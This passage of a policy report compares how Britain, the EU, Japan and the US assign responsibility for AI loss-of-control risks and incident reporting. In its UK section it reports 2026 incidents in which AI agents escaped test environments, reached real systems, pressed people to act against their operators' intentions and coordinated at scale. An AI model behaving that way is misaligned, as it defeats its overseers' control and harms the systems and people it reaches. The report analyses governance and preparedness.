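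The 2026 edition added a risk called "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. This category might cover some of the damage an AI agent could do, though planning for a faulty software update is different from planning for software that resists removal.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't commit to including them, but replied that the technology department's own AI risk register already did. A department's internal register records the risk, but it doesn't by itself give other departments anything to plan for.

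### Who holds each risk in Britain

Biological risk has the clearest arrangements. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes Britain's current biological security strategy, which dates from 2023 and has 15 intended outcomes and yearly progress reports. It also describes the country's largest ever pandemic exercise, which brought together departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local responders over three main days. The Cabinet Office houses the COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 from separate teams for long-term planning and crisis response.

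On cyber risk, AISI measures what models can do and the NCSC advises defenders. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. AISI tests models with their developers' cooperation and can't order anyone to fix them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that AISI had more than a hundred technical experts.

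At least five bodies share responsibility for loss of control. AISI researches it, the technology department has listed it in its register, and the NCSC publishes advice on using AI agents safely. The Cabinet Office has issued the main government statements about it since September. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, said in a speech quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking deeply about the danger. This work is useful, but a hospital manager still wouldn't know from it which body to call.

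A reorganisation has made the UK's division of responsibility less clear. By October 2026 two new departments had appeared in official announcements, one for business, innovation, science and trade and one for digital, culture, media and sport. Narayan had a seat at the cabinet table and made statements through the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Whoever inherited that department's AI risk register probably inherited the loss-of-control entry too, but the public can't easily tell who that is.

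### The gap that critics found, and the government's reply

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, first called for a national system for reporting AI incidents, as ITPro reported in *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. In September 2025 it concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Voluntary commitments from AI companies were "imperfect and fragile", according to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

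The Centre wanted a law giving ministers emergency powers to demand information from an AI company, direct its actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The Centre also wanted a national AI security strategy modelled on the biological security strategy, which would presumably have to name an owner for each part of the work.

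The Alan Turing Institute also called for an AI crisis strategy, in a report covered by *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). The institute was concerned about people using AI to spread lies after a terrorist attack, rather than about deception by the models themselves.

Ministers' answers in early 2026 did little to close the gap. An MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government. Narayan replied on 5 March by citing AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals, but he named no coordinating mechanism. He said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Later that month an MP asked how AISI received systematic information about incidents in critical infrastructure, and Narayan pointed to AISI's close collaboration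 with developers. This was at best a partial answer, because a developer may well not know that its model has caused trouble at a power station.

The summer's incidents with AI agents changed the government's position. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that agents had broken out of test environments, reached real systems and tried to get people to do things their operators hadn't intended. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. He announced £115 million for two programmes but didn't say how much each would get. One is on AI and biosecurity, and the other is to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents.

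Narayan also thought that existing security advice and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which all arose in testing or development. That is reassuring as long as developers follow the advice, but he added that the victims were affected even though they had met their countries' cybersecurity standards.

One of the incidents happened during AISI's own cyber tests in July. AISI stopped the work, investigated itself and published the results. Its response was candid, but the incident is also a reason not to make AISI the only owner of autonomy risks, because someone else should probably investigate when a government tester loses control of an agent.

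In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with loss of control. It would also look at how to report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to agent incidents, and a prime minister's AI taskforce was leading wider work. Ministers have accepted much of the Centre's analysis but so far have promised only to examine some of its recommendations. Neither the September statement nor the October one names a lead department to handle an escaped agent.

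At the end of November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

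In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham replied with the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. An international deal might help with developers abroad, but it wouldn't determine which British department is responsible for the risks of dual-use AI.

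### One regulator in the European Union

The EU began by regulating AI models rather than by planning for emergencies. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all member states, has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of widespread harm to the public from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 American proposal. The European Commission can also designate an equally capable model that was trained with less computation.

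The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has given that work to the AI Office.

Loss of control is explicitly part of the job. The Act's introductory text mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that they must always assess:

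- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber abilities;
- harmful manipulation.

Under the code, a developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. No nationwide American rule sets comparable deadlines for AI developers.

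The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

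Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. National authorities supervise most uses of AI in particular sectors, such as hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028.

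The AI Office can regulate a dangerous model, but it has no hospitals, police or vaccine programme. If an agent built on a released model copied patient records from a hospital in Lyon, France's cybersecurity agency would help the hospital and French police would investigate. The hospital would normally have 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the data protection authority. The developer might have to tell the AI Office within fifteen days, if the breach counted as a serious violation of the patients' rights. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

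The answer is less clear if the agent is unreleased. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a sandbox test remained exempt even after the agent got out, and a regulator could reply that the escape turned it into a test in real-world conditions. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved tests, so such a dispute is plausible, and a court may eventually have to settle it.

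A lack of expertise could also limit the office. In his October speech, Narayan said that early British factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, though only four for thousands of mills. The EU has passed the law and now needs enough inspectors who understand frontier models. In 2025 the Commission sought outside technical help worth about €9 million, with a separate contract for loss of control. Britain has roughly the opposite problem, since AISI has the experts but can't compel a developer to do anything.

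### Japan's shared institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. About ten ministries and agencies take part, including those responsible for foreign affairs, defence, policing, communications, education and digital policy. The Cabinet Office leads the committee that brings them together, and national research institutes also contribute.

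Like the American TRAINS taskforce, the Japanese institute brings together many kinds of expertise. But TRAINS borrows people for particular tests, whereas the institute has a standing office and writes guidance for the whole country. In September 2024 it published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. The evaluation guide listed ten things to check, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and high-risk or unintended use, but had no separate item for model autonomy.

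The institute isn't a regulator. Japan's AI law of May 2025 is meant mainly to promote the technology and has no fines. It created an AI headquarters, which includes all cabinet ministers and is chaired by the prime minister. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies advice, and companies are expected to cooperate. Otherwise, ministries use their existing powers in their own sectors.

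Japan would probably give an emergency to its existing bodies. After COVID-19 it set up a crisis agency for epidemics in the Cabinet Secretariat and an institute for health security, and it also has a national cybersecurity office. None of these is well suited to handling an escaped AI agent. The prime minister's headquarters could assign the case quickly because every minister belongs to it, but a committee of the whole cabinet can't monitor AI agents from day to day.

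Sharing the institute makes it less likely that one ministry will keep a test result to itself, but it also lets each ministry assume another will act, the kind of shirking Sagan described. The institute would need a rule, similar to Britain's, for who takes over when a test goes badly.

### The four systems compared

The table shows the arrangements at the end of 2026, including the American ones.

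| | Who tests models | Who receives incident reports | Who responds | Who owns autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI by agreement; the NSA for cyber | No single office; an early-warning system is in preparation | Agencies according to the type of harm | Nobody |
| United Kingdom | AISI by agreement | No general channel for AI; the government is considering one | The lead department, with COBR in the worst cases | Several bodies, with no named lead |
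| European Union | Developers by law; the AI Office can test too | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Mostly member states; the Commission can restrict a model | The AI Office as regulator, but nobody for the response |
| Japan | Developers, with guidance from the shared institute | No general duty to report | Existing ministries and crisis agencies | Nobody |

The EU has the strongest system for reporting and is the only one of the four with a named body responsible for autonomy risks. Britain has the best rule for unexpected emergencies. A government could combine the two approaches, with a regulator that receives reports from developers and a central office that picks a lead when a report doesn't fit any department. The United States could copy the British part fairly easily, since a president can name a default lead by executive order, but copying the European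 part would take an act of Congress.

None of the four has faced a large AI emergency, so the table compares duties on paper. It can show which jobs have no owner, and agencies are unlikely to prepare properly for a job that isn't theirs, but it can't show whether the owners do their jobs well. The small incidents so far are slightly better evidence. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and a legal deadline might have shortened that delay.

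*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols before such incidents happen. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic about international rules and suggests that rapid progress may come only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. If that is right, the first serious emergency could change agencies' responsibilities within weeks, much as Mythos gave Treasury a job few people expected.

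High preparedness scores have misled governments before. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness. Both countries then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of COVID-19.
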